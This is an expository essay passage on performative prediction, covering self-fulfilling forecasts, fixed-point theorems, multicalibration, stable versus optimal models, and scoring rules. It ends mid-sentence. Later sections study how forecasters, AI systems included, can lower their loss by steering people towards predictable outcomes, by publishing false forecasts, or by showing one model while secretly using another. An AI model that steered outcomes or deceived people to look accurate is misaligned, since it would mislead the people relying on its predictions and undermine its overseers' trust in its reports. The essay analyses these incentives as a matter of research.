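So far, a reliable model has been one whose predictions are true. In *Austinian model evaluation*, van Basshuysen (2023) argues that some models should meet a different standard. Austin held that performative utterances, such as bets and apologies, are happy or unhappy rather than true or false. An utterance is happy if the speaker achieves what they used it for. Van Basshuysen applies this idea, called felicity, to models that people use to change something.

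The proposal builds on the philosopher Wendy Parker's view that a model is good or bad only relative to a purpose. A model is adequate for a purpose if using it achieves that purpose, either in one case or reliably across many. Parker allows practical purposes as well as prediction and explanation, and van Basshuysen argues that changing the world can be one of them. Economists who design government auctions, for instance, use a model to write rules that will lead bidders to behave as the model describes. The model is adequate if the auction achieves what the government wanted.

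Success in one place may not carry over to another. Some European countries copied Britain's successful auction of 3G mobile licences without enough attention to local differences, and their auctions failed. Durán illustrates a similar point about reliability with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

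A prediction can come true even if using the model achieved nothing. Van Basshuysen imagines a government that pays people to get vaccinated because a model predicts that this will bring uptake to a target level. Uptake reaches the target, but people were going to get vaccinated anyway to protect their families. Using a model can also achieve something even though its prediction turns out false, as when a dire epidemic forecast leads people to keep their distance and so prevents the outcome it predicted.

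By this standard, the hospital's programme is a success if its calls prevent readmissions. But that success does not show how much the predictions contributed. Suppose a call lowers any patient's risk by a third. Phoning the 100 patients with a risk of 30% then prevents ten readmissions. If another 100 patients have a risk of 10%, and nurses phone 100 of the 200 at random, they prevent 6.7 on average. Using the model therefore prevents only 3.3 more readmissions than calling at random.

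### Who decides what the model is for

If success is what counts, developers may be tempted to adjust predictions until people do what the developers think is right. Suppose a developer believes patients with diabetes benefit most from a call. The model gives them a risk of 20%, below the hospital's threshold of 25%, so the developer quietly raises their scores to 30%. This may well prevent readmissions, but the nurses think the scores are estimates of risk, and if their time is limited, other patients lose their calls.

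Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard made a general objection of this kind in 2022, in response to an earlier paper by van Basshuysen, Donal Khosrowi and others on models of COVID-19. They argue that the public and its representatives need impartial estimates to decide whether a policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that scientists who build a model to bring about a certain outcome have already made that decision for the public. They conclude that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model".

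Khosrowi shares part of this worry. Ortmann (2025) reports in *Performative Paternalism* that Khosrowi proposes modellers should make choices they would still make if they changed their minds about which outcomes are desirable. This rules out raising the diabetic patients' scores. The developer could still recommend a lower threshold for these patients, and the hospital's managers could see and reject that recommendation.

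Van Basshuysen replies that the problem in such cases is deception, and that people can pursue a legitimate purpose by illegitimate means. A modeller who exaggerates the danger of a disease to get more people vaccinated acts wrongly, even if the exaggeration works. When officials use an honestly built model to compare policies, their choice has not yet had any effects that could distort the comparison. This reply seems right for the hospital, which can use the model to reduce readmissions without misleading anyone if it reports the scores honestly and discloses the threshold.

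Ortmann gives a fuller account of what can be wrong with using a model to change behaviour. Scientists may conceal that they are doing it, make a decision that belongs to someone else, misdescribe the situation, or impose an outcome that some of the people affected do not want. The developer who secretly raises scores could be doing all four. Economists who design an auction for a government usually avoid these wrongs because they work openly and at the government's request.

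Winsberg and Harvard want scientists to offer conditional predictions, such as "if you do this, that will follow", and leave the decision to others. Ortmann points out that even these can be performative. If an economist announces that a bank will fail once 10% of its customers withdraw their money, the announcement may cause so much anxiety that 5% is enough. Conditional predictions work better in the hospital, because reading them doesn't change the risks they describe. A nurse who reads that a patient's risk is 30% without a call and 20% with one can use those numbers to decide whether to call.

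Ortmann also doubts that scientists can stay neutral by ignoring the effects they expect. If a model is already doing harm, they can keep using it, say nothing more or replace it, and each option affects people who have not agreed to it. Ortmann concludes that some paternalism is then justified. But having to choose does not entitle scientists to choose in secret. Ortmann thinks disclosure is sometimes impractical, for instance in a short summary for policymakers, but a hospital or an employer can usually explain its choice in the instructions that come with the scores.

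In a later paper, *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen (2025) argues that the real danger is that a prediction or finding has more influence than its quality warrants. "Performative power" here means the influence of a particular prediction or finding, whereas Hardt and colleagues use the term for the largest change a firm could cause. A finding's influence depends on how many people it reaches, whether they believe it and whether it matters to them. For example, in 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of GDP, and the finding was used to justify austerity in many countries. Three years later, a graduate student and two co-authors found a spreadsheet error and flaws in the method.

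The same reasoning applies to hiring. A poor score does limited harm to an applicant if only one company uses it, but may keep her out of work if every company does. Van Basshuysen holds scientists responsible for the quality and foreseeable harms of their predictions, and wants universities, journals, the press and political institutions to share responsibility for how much influence those predictions have. But the paper doesn't specify when influence becomes too concentrated. In *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, Winsberg and Harvard suggest that the public could help manage the value judgements that go into models.

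### Standards to choose from

One organisation may need more than one standard. A nurse deciding whom to phone needs the risk if no call is made, while a manager planning beds needs the risk after the calls.

Low loss on induced data needs particular care as a standard because a platform can achieve it in different ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, where the platform reduces its errors by finding out what its users will do, from steering, where it does so by getting them to do what it predicts.

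| Standard | Question it answers | For 100 patients with a score of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past data | Did the model predict earlier cases well? | Did about 30 in 100 such patients return before the calls began? |
| Predictions that come true | Do outcomes match the predictions now that people act on them? | Do about 30 return even with the calls? |
| Lowest loss on induced data | Would any other model have smaller errors on the data it would itself produce? | Would another model, with the calls it led to, have smaller errors across all patients? |
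| Counterfactual accuracy | Do the predictions match what would have happened without the model? | Would about 30 have returned if nobody had phoned because of the scores? |
| Better outcomes | Are people better off because of the model? | Do fewer patients return than if nurses chose whom to phone in another way? |

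## Requiring that published predictions come true

The manager who plans the hospital's beds wants predictions that are still right after the nurses make their calls. Morgenstern doubted in 1928 that economists could ever publish such a prediction. If a forecaster published a figure corrected for people's reaction, people would react to the corrected figure, and so on without end.

Suppose a traffic service publishes the probability $p$ of a jam on a ring road each evening. If it announces 0%, drivers crowd onto the road and the chance of a jam is 80%. Each extra percentage point in the forecast keeps some drivers away and lowers the chance by half a point, so the actual chance is

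$$R(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p$$

If the service announces 80%, the chance falls to 40%. If it then announces 40%, the chance is 60%. Repeating this correction gives 50%, 55% and 52.5%, and each forecast is wrong once drivers have read it. But the equation $p = 0.8 - 0.5p$ has a solution, about 0.533. If the service announces 53.3%, enough drivers stay away to make the chance 53.3%, so the forecast matches the frequency observed over many such evenings.

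### The theorem of 1954

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) contains a proof that some forecast will come true when published, whenever the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast. Its example is a market in which suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Simon proved the same for election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the likely winner or towards the underdog.

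For a single number between 0 and 1, the proof is short. Let $g(p) = R(p) - p$, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the prediction. Since $R(p)$ is always between 0 and 1, $g(0) \ge 0$ and $g(1) \le 0$. If $R$ is continuous, $g$ is too, so by the intermediate value theorem there is some $p$ where $g(p) = 0$, which means $R(p) = p$. For many numbers at once, such as the prices of all goods in an economy, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this argument.

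The proof does not require the forecaster's corrections to converge. The philosopher Roger Buck assumed that it did, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was a tempting mistake. If $R(p) = 1 - p$, a forecaster who starts at 80% will correct it to 20%, then back to 80%, and so on indefinitely, even though a forecast of 50% would be correct.

To find the right forecast without trial and error, the service has to know $R$. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. If drivers react only half as strongly as the service assumes, then $R(p) = 0.8 - 0.25p$ and the right forecast is 64%. If the service announced 53.3%, the chance of a jam would be 66.7%.

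Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is making a correct private forecast, meaning one that isn't published. That seems too optimistic if the forecaster must also know how people respond to a published forecast. Palacio-Vera partly defends the conclusion with a model in which people learn from their own mistaken expectations. In the model, if enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. This holds even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe the public forecast.

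Continuity also may not help in a more complicated economy. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When the response jumps

Organisations often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold, which makes $R$ jump. The hospital's 100 patients return at a rate of 30% without a call and 20% with one. Suppose nurses phone only patients with a score of 25% or more. Then 20% return if the model gives these patients any score of at least 25%, and 30% return if it gives them a lower one, so no score comes true.

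As an extreme case, suppose engineers open a dam's gates whenever the published chance of an overflow is 50% or more. Suppose also that the dam always overflows if the gates stay closed and never does if they are open. Any forecast below 50% then guarantees an overflow, and any other forecast prevents one, so every possible forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

The forecaster can avoid this by tossing a coin each day and publishing either $0.5 - a$ or $0.5 + a$, where $a$ is small. The average forecast is 50%, and the dam overflows on half the days.

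Someone checking her record might look at more than the average. Let $c(p)$ be a test, a function that gives some forecasts more weight than others, and multiply each error $y - p$ by it, where $y$ is the outcome. The average weighted error is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.5+a)\,\big[\,c(0.5-a) - c(0.5+a)\,\big]$$

If $c$ is continuous, the two values in the bracket get closer as $a$ shrinks, and the error goes to zero. With $a = 0.01$ and $c(p) = p$, the error is about half a percentage point. The forecaster can therefore pass any test that is continuous in $p$ by making $a$ small enough to meet whatever accuracy the checker demands.

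She still fails a test that treats 49% and 51% as different forecasts, because the dam overflows every time she publishes 49% and never when she publishes 51%. Anyone who noticed this would take a forecast of 49% to mean that the dam will certainly overflow.

### Learning predictions that come true

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the forecast in the 1954 papers was a single number for the whole economy. A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person from that person's features, and it may be too simple to be right about everyone even if its predictions are never published. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo asks whether such a model can still make published predictions that come true, and how a developer could find one without knowing how people respond to predictions.

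Perdomo calls the standard performative multicalibration. A model meets it with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, for every test $c$ in a chosen collection $\mathcal C$,

$$\big|\,\mathbb E\,[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a person's features, $p$ is the prediction, which the model may choose partly at random, and $y$ is the outcome that follows that prediction. If $c$ is always 1, the average prediction must match the average outcome, which the theorem of 1954 provides. If $c$ is 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else, the two averages must match for patients over 70. Other tests give more weight to patients with high scores. If a model passes all these tests, an observer might think it was a very good model that had no influence on the outcomes.

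The method for finding such a model comes from a game. In each round, an algorithm makes a prediction, and an opponent who knows it then chooses the outcome. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains how the algorithm can keep its errors in balance without knowing anything about the future.

Suppose the only test is that the average prediction must match the average outcome. The algorithm keeps a running total $S$ of outcomes minus predictions. It predicts 1 if $S$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. After the next outcome, the square of the total is

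$$(S + y - p)^2 = S^2 + 2S(y-p) + (y-p)^2$$

The middle term is never positive. If $S$ is above zero, the prediction is 1, so $y - p$ cannot be positive. If $S$ is zero or less, the prediction is 0, so $y - p$ cannot be negative. The last term is at most 1, so the square of the total grows by at most 1 per round. After $T$ rounds, the total is at most $\sqrt T$ and the average error is at most $1/\sqrt T$.

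This rule amounts to predicting whatever happened last time. At the dam, it would forecast 0%, then 100%, then 0% again, and be completely wrong every day, though its forecasts would be right on average. The test $c(p) = p$ detects this because the forecasts of 100% have large errors that nothing offsets.

With more tests, the algorithm calculates a total $S(p)$ of past errors for each prediction $p$ it could make, giving more weight to errors from cases and predictions that the tests treat as similar. If $S(1)$ is zero or more, the algorithm predicts 1, and if $S(0)$ is zero or less, it predicts 0. Otherwise, $S(p)$ is zero somewhere between 0 and 1, by the same argument about continuous functions that proves the 1954 theorem, and the algorithm finds that point by repeatedly halving the interval.

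This time, the continuous function comes from the developer's tests rather than people's behaviour. The opponent in the game may choose outcomes in any way, so the guarantee also covers nurses who start phoning at exactly 25%. Earlier methods for finding models that stay accurate after deployment required a smooth response, which ruled out such thresholds.

To turn the game into a model, the developer runs the algorithm on $n$ people, one at a time, and records the prediction rule it used in each round. The finished model picks one of these $n$ rules at random for each new person. For a finite collection of $|\mathcal C|$ tests that are continuous in $p$ and take values between −1 and 1, Perdomo proves that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error on every test is at most

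$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal C|}{n}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal C| + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as it does when a statistician estimates an average from a sample. No method can improve on that rate without further assumptions. With ten tests and a $\delta$ of 5%, the limit on the error is about 12 percentage points after 10,000 people and 1.2 points after a million. Actual errors may be much smaller, since the formula covers the worst case. However, an error in a small group counts only in proportion to the group's size, so a limit of 1.2 points allows an error of 12 points among a tenth of the patients.

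### Conditions and stricter tests

Perdomo's proof applies only to outcome performativity, where predictions can change people's outcomes but not their features. It also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own features and prediction, so the guarantee fails if nurses phone only the 100 patients with the highest scores. Finally, the algorithm needs each outcome before it makes the next prediction, but a hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient has returned.

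An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) presents the first algorithms for this kind of game that work when the learner observes only part of the outcomes. Perdomo's result applies to any algorithm with the required guarantee, so better algorithms for the game can improve the models too.

Tests that single out exact predicted values are harder to pass. If people respond to the exact number they see, as the engineers at the dam do, and $R(p) = p$ has no solution, no model can pass these tests, however much data the developer has. Even when outcomes don't depend on the predictions, the errors can shrink more slowly. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) adds up the errors at each predicted value and proves that, in the worst case, the total must grow at least in proportion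 to $T^{2/3}$, so the average error shrinks no faster than $1/T^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants, a million cases bring the average error down to 0.01, compared with 0.001 at the faster rate.

### True predictions with the largest possible loss

Suppose a rating agency publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If the published figure is above 50%, all the depositors withdraw their money, and if it is below 50%, none do. At exactly 50%, they are so evenly divided that a run is as likely as not.

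| Published chance | What happens | Does it come true? | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No run | Yes | 0 |
| 50% | A run half the time | Yes | 0.25 |
| 100% | A run | Yes | 0 |

A forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it has the highest loss of any constant forecast. A forecast of 60%, for example, causes a run and has a loss of only 0.16. For an ordinary coin toss, 50% would be the best forecast and the forecaster would not be to blame for the uncertainty, but here the agency creates the uncertainty by publishing 50%.

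The example in Perdomo's paper is less drastic but is a stronger objection to the standard. If the prediction $p$ is 0.5 or less, the chance of the event is $p + 0.01$, and if it is higher, the chance is $p - 0.01$. No single prediction is exactly right. A model that chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test as closely as one likes, yet its loss is about 0.25, nearly the highest any constant prediction can have. Predicting 0 or 1 has a loss of only 0.01, but each differs from the event's resulting probability by one percentage point. A developer who insisted on a tolerance below one percentage point would have to reject both of these predictions and could accept the random model, which tells people almost nothing about what will happen.

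Perdomo also proves that, with suitable tests, a model whose predictions come true is performatively stable, which means that no alternative in a chosen class does better on the data the model induces. In the example, the alternatives do better only on data they would induce themselves.

Squared loss ordinarily rewards honest probabilities, but a forecaster whose forecast affects the outcome may reduce it by publishing a false one. Suppose that publishing a forecast $p$ makes the event's probability $R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$. A forecast of 40% comes true and has an average loss of 0.24. A forecast of 0% is wrong, because the event then happens 20% of the time, but its average loss is only 0.20. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that the forecaster gains both from being accurate and from making the outcome easier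 to predict.

Low loss is not enough to choose a good forecast either. The agency's forecast has zero loss whether it publishes 0% or 100%, but the bank survives only if the agency publishes 0%.

The hospital could use the random method for its 100 patients. If it gives half of them a score just below 25% and the other half a score just above, nurses phone 50 people. Ten of those 50 return, along with 15 of the 50 who weren't phoned, for a total of 25, as predicted. The bed manager can rely on that total, and the hospital can compare the two halves to measure the calls' effect. However, only 20 patients would return if nurses phoned all 100.

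## Comparing models on the data each one produces

A developer who wants the smallest errors after deployment has to judge each model on the data that its own deployment would produce. Organisations usually score all the models on the same records instead, but those records reflect whichever model was in use at the time.

Take a rating agency that publishes the chance $p$ that a small company will default within a year. Lenders charge companies with a worse rating more interest, which makes default more likely. For one group of similar companies, the chance of default is

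$$R(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p$$

and the agency measures its errors by squared loss. It could publish the forecast that comes true. Solving $p = 0.2 + 0.4p$ gives $p = 1/3$. A third of the companies then default, and the average loss is

$$\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac13\right)^2 + \tfrac23\left(\tfrac13\right)^2 = \tfrac29 \approx 0.222$$

If the agency publishes 0% instead, 20% of the companies default. Each default adds a loss of 1 and the other companies add nothing, so the average loss is 0.2. This is lower than the loss from the earlier forecast, even though the 0% forecast underestimates the default rate by 20 percentage points.

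To see why, split the average loss into two parts:

$$\big(p - R(p)\big)^2 + R(p)\big(1-R(p)\big)$$

The first part is the error of the forecast. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true default rate, and it shrinks as the rate moves away from one half. Publishing 0% instead of 33.3% raises the first part from 0 to 0.04 but lowers the second from 0.222 to 0.16. The whole gain comes from making defaults rarer. Filling in $R(p)$ gives

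$$(0.6p-0.2)^2 + (0.2+0.4p)(0.8-0.4p) = 0.2 + 0.2p^2$$

so no forecast has a lower loss than 0%.

### What current data can certify

Perdomo and colleagues define both standards with the decoupled risk, which is the average loss of one model on the data that another induces:

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')$ is the expected loss of model $\theta'$ on the data that result from deploying model $\theta$. A model's performative risk is $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$, its expected loss on the data its own deployment produces. The model is performatively stable if no alternative $\theta'$ has a lower expected loss on those same data, meaning $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta) \le \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')$ for every $\theta'$. It is performatively optimal if $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta) \le \mathrm{DPR}(\theta',\theta')$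 for every $\theta'$, where each model is scored on the data it would itself produce.

For the rating agency, three forecasts compare as follows:

| Published forecast | Default rate | Loss of 0% on these data | Loss of 20% | Loss of 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.178 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.280 | 0.208 | 0.204 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 | 0.240 | 0.222 |

An agency that publishes 33.3% has only the data in the last row. It can confirm from these records that no other forecast fits them better, so its forecast is stable. It can't learn that 0% would have a lower loss in use, because 0% does worst of the three on those records.

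If an agency already published 0%, both 20% and 33.3% would fit its records better, but switching would raise its loss, to 0.208 for 20% or 0.222 for 33.3%. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is a property of a single model, whereas confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how every other model would do on the data that model would produce.

Many organisations score an old and a new model on last year's records before replacing the old one. This test estimates the decoupled risk. If the new model has the lower loss, the old one was not stable, but the new one may still do worse once it is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write a new model's performative risk as the sum of two terms. The first is its loss on current data, which is all that a test on old records measures. The second is the change in that loss when data produced under the new model replace the current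 data. Learning reduces the first term, and steering reduces the second. For an agency that moves from 33.3% to 0%, the first term is 0.333 and the second is −0.133.

### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

If feedback is weak, the two kinds of model may be close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

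Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the parameters, and $L_z$ limits how much the loss changes per unit of change in the data. The loss must also be strongly convex in the parameters, which means that its upward curvature is at least some positive amount $\gamma$ everywhere.

The bound comes from comparing two effects of moving a distance $d$ away from the stable model. On the stable model's data, the move raises the loss by at least $\gamma d^2/2$. It also shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon d$, which can lower the loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$. The move can therefore lower the loss overall only if $d$ is below $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$. For the rating agency, $\varepsilon = 0.4$, $L_z = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, so the bound is 0.4, and the actual distance is 0.333.

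With a loss that is very sensitive to the data, the bound can be too wide to mean anything. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem whose only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. Their example is abstract, but it could describe a video platform that chooses how much to promote a genre, on a scale $\theta$ from 0 to 10. Promotion costs $\theta^2/2$ and brings in $\theta z$, where $z$ is the viewers' interest. If promotion creates that interest, with $z = 0.75\theta$, the platform's profit is

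$$0.75\theta^2 - 0.5\theta^2 = 0.25\theta^2$$

Promoting nothing is stable because promotion only costs money when there is no interest. It is also the worst choice, and full promotion would earn 25. A platform that keeps adjusting to the interest it observes will cut promotion from 10 to 7.5, then to 5.6, and eventually to nothing. The 2020 bound allows a distance of 15 here, which rules nothing out because no two choices are more than 10 apart.

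In another of their examples, the average outcome is the same whatever the model predicts, but outcomes vary more when the prediction is higher. If the average is 100 and the standard deviation equals the prediction, then 100 is stable and 50 is optimal. Predicting 50 is only half the true average, but it makes the outcomes much less variable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) leaves for future work the problem of finding natural settings in which stable models are also optimal.

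### Finding the optimal model

To find an optimal model, an organisation needs data about models it isn't using. One method is to deploy slightly different versions and move towards those with a lower loss. If the agency publishes 30% for some companies and 40% for others, the average losses will be 0.218 and 0.232, so it should lower its forecast. The difference is small compared with the variation between companies, so the agency needs about 1,800 companies per forecast to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

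Going downhill in this way reliably leads to the optimum only if the performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex under two conditions. The first is that $\varepsilon \le \gamma/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. The second is that the data produced by averaging two models' parameters never gives a higher loss than a mixture of the two models' own data. The agency meets both conditions as long as each extra point in its forecast raises the default rate by no more than half a point. If the effect is stronger, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%, and small steps may lead to the wrong one.

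A second method is to estimate the distribution map and then use the estimate to search for the best model. If the agency publishes 20% for some companies and 50% for others, it will find default rates of about 28% and 40%. If it assumes the relationship is linear, it can recover $R(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p$ and calculate the loss of every forecast without publishing any more. For models with more parameters, Miller and colleagues deploy many randomly chosen models, estimate how the data shift with the parameters, and collect further data under a model whose parameters are all zero.

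Estimating how the data shift with the model's parameters takes far less data than trial and error if the assumed form of the shift is right. To keep the excess loss of a model with $d$ parameters to at most $\Delta$, trial and error needs on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ cases, while estimation needs about $d/\Delta$ when the shift is linear in the parameters. Ignoring constants, with ten parameters and an excess loss of 0.01, trial and error needs a million cases and estimation needs a thousand. In Miller and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants who adjust their features, estimation needed a few thousand cases, while trial and error had not fully settled after a million.

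If the assumed form is wrong, more data will not remove the resulting error. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a result by Lin and Zrnic that, when data are scarce, even a somewhat wrong map can lead to a better model than searching without a map.

Organisations can also derive the map from assumptions about what people want. Fybish and Susnjak describe methods that infer applicants' costs and benefits from their reactions to earlier models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that the usual assumption that applicants are perfectly rational leads to rules that burden applicants especially heavily.

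When the performative risk has several local minima, the organisation has to explore more widely, but it doesn't have to deploy every model. After each deployment, it can score all the other models on the new data. Jagadeesan and colleagues, whose method Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, combine these scores with a limit on how far the data can shift. On the data from a forecast of 33.3%, a forecast of 100% has a loss of 0.667. Publishing the 100% forecast could change the data enough to lower that loss by at most 0.267, to 0.4, which is still worse than the 33.3% forecast's loss of 0.222. The agency can rule out every forecast above 73.3% in this way, but it can't rule out 0% without trying it.

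Comparing models on the data each one produces is harder than reaching stability. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a method that finds a stable mixture of models with few deployments, even if people's responses change abruptly.

### Lower loss by making people predictable

Publishing 0% happened to reduce defaults, but squared loss takes no account of which outcome is good. Suppose a riskier group of companies defaults with probability $0.4 + 0.4p$. The forecast that comes true is now 66.7%, with a loss of 0.222, and the optimal forecast is 100%, with a loss of 0.2. Publishing 100% raises the default rate to 80%. Publishing 0% would keep the rate at 40%, but its loss is 0.4. An agency that minimises its loss therefore reduces defaults among the safer companies and increases them as much as it can among the riskier ones.

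This is a serious objection to performative risk as a standard of reliability. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies it for yes-or-no outcomes. In the paper's model, the probability of the outcome is a weighted average of the prediction and a baseline. With a baseline of one third and a weight of 40% on the prediction, this probability is $0.2 + 0.4p$, as it was for the first group of companies. An agency that published the baseline would be right and would leave the default rate unchanged. Whenever predictions are self-fulfilling, minimising performative risk instead pushes both the prediction and the outcome towards an extreme.

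The results differ for self-negating predictions. In the traffic example, the baseline chance of a jam is 60%, and publishing a forecast of $p$ changes it to $0.8 - 0.5p$. If the service publishes 60%, the chance falls to 50%. The forecast that minimises performative risk is 52.5%, which makes the chance 53.8%. This forecast is more accurate than the baseline and disturbs the traffic less.

A developer can still have an incentive to exaggerate when predictions are self-negating. Suppose nurses do more for patients with higher scores, so that a patient with score $p$ has a readmission risk of $0.28 - 0.4p$. A score of 20% is accurate, since 20% of patients then return. But a score of 26.7% gives the lowest loss, even though only 17.3% of patients then return. The hospital may welcome the lower readmission rate, but the score it gives its nurses overstates the risk.

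Tsoy and colleagues also consider a developer who updates a model so fast that the loss is measured before people react. Over a single period, this developer does best by predicting the current rate. But if the next period's loss counts too, the developer again has a reason to distort the first prediction, because that prediction changes how predictable people will be later.

A company that sells predictions may have a direct interest in steering. Shmueli (2020) argues in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* that platforms can make their predictions look better by pushing users towards the predicted behaviour. The apparent accuracy may disappear when a business customer uses the predictions elsewhere, and the push may work against what the customer wants. For example, an insurer might buy predictions of risky driving to prevent accidents, but the platform's predictions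 look more accurate if the accidents happen.

Accuracy can also rise without anyone trying to steer people's behaviour. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI system predicted their choices. The system's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants changed their behaviour, even though its prediction method stayed the same.

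How much a firm can gain from steering depends on its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the loss of a model fitted to current data exceeds that of the optimal model by at most an amount proportional to the firm's performative power. A small agency that lenders ignore gains nothing by publishing a false forecast.

### Whether a better scoring rule would help

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared loss and the logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models have this property only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. That leaves the question of whether some other proper rule would still work when the forecast does affect it.

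*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule always gives its best score to a forecast that comes true. For any such rule, outcomes can respond to forecasts in a way that makes exactly one forecast come true while a different one scores better. If the response varies smoothly and follows no special pattern, then with probability 1 the best-scoring forecast either does not come true or gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

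They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For squared loss and two outcomes, the limit is

$$|p-R(p)| \le \varepsilon\,\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback. The agency's forecast of 0% could therefore be wrong by at most $0.4 \times 0.5$, or 20 percentage points, which is exactly its error. Forecasts near 50% have to be nearly right. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

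If there are two possible outcomes and the strength of the feedback has a known limit, a forecaster's employer can make the error as small as desired by choosing the right scoring rule. Such a rule has to penalize mistakes at some probabilities vastly more than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

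Even with two outcomes, a forecaster may have several honest forecasts to choose from. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The special scoring rule gives the best score to either the lowest or the highest of these, so the newspaper could reward the forecast that makes a run most likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer to change what the forecaster optimises. If a training method adjusts the forecast to fit the observed outcomes and treats those outcomes as given, the forecaster has no incentive to steer them. Any forecast the method settles on is stable, and under a strictly proper scoring rule, a stable forecast comes true. If several forecasts would come true, which one the method reaches depends on the starting point and other accidents. This doesn't protect the bank, because the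 method may still settle on 90%.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having several forecasters compete when someone will choose an action based on their predictions. Their scores add up to zero, so a forecaster gains only by doing better than the others, and making an outcome easier for everyone to predict brings no advantage in itself.

### Publishing one model and using another

An agency can get an even lower loss by keeping two forecasts. It can publish a forecast of 0%, which keeps the default rate at 20%, and privately use a forecast of 20% for its own investments. The private forecast is right, and its loss is 0.16.

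*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. If the loss is strongly convex and the optimal model is not stable, an institution can always lower its loss further by showing people one model and using another. In one example, a bank's website offers a simplified credit score. Applicants change their finances to improve that score, but the bank uses a secret model to decide who gets a loan.

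They tested the idea on a public credit dataset with simulated applicants, and the pair of models was more accurate than the best single model. They then added a penalty for the difference between the two models, representing the risk of getting caught. When the penalty was light enough to keep the bank's performance acceptable, the models still differed greatly. The rating agency example shows why a modest limit may not be enough. If the agency has to keep its private forecast within five points of the published one, it will publish 0% and use 5%. Its loss will be 0.18, which is still lower than if it honestly published any single forecast.

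Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat deceptive disclosure like deceptive advertising. But their simulated applicants never discover the deception. Real applicants may compare experiences and stop trusting the published score, which would limit what the bank can gain from deceiving them.

### Choosing a loss that counts the outcome

One reply to the steering objection is that the agency chose the wrong loss. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, distinguish losses for forecasting, such as squared error, from losses for steering, which depend only on the outcome. If the outcome $y$ is 1 when a pupil graduates and 0 otherwise, minimising the loss $1-y$ means choosing the model that leads the most pupils to graduate, whether or not its predictions are right.

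An organisation can also combine the two. Suppose the agency adds a penalty $w$ for every default. For the riskier companies, the average loss becomes

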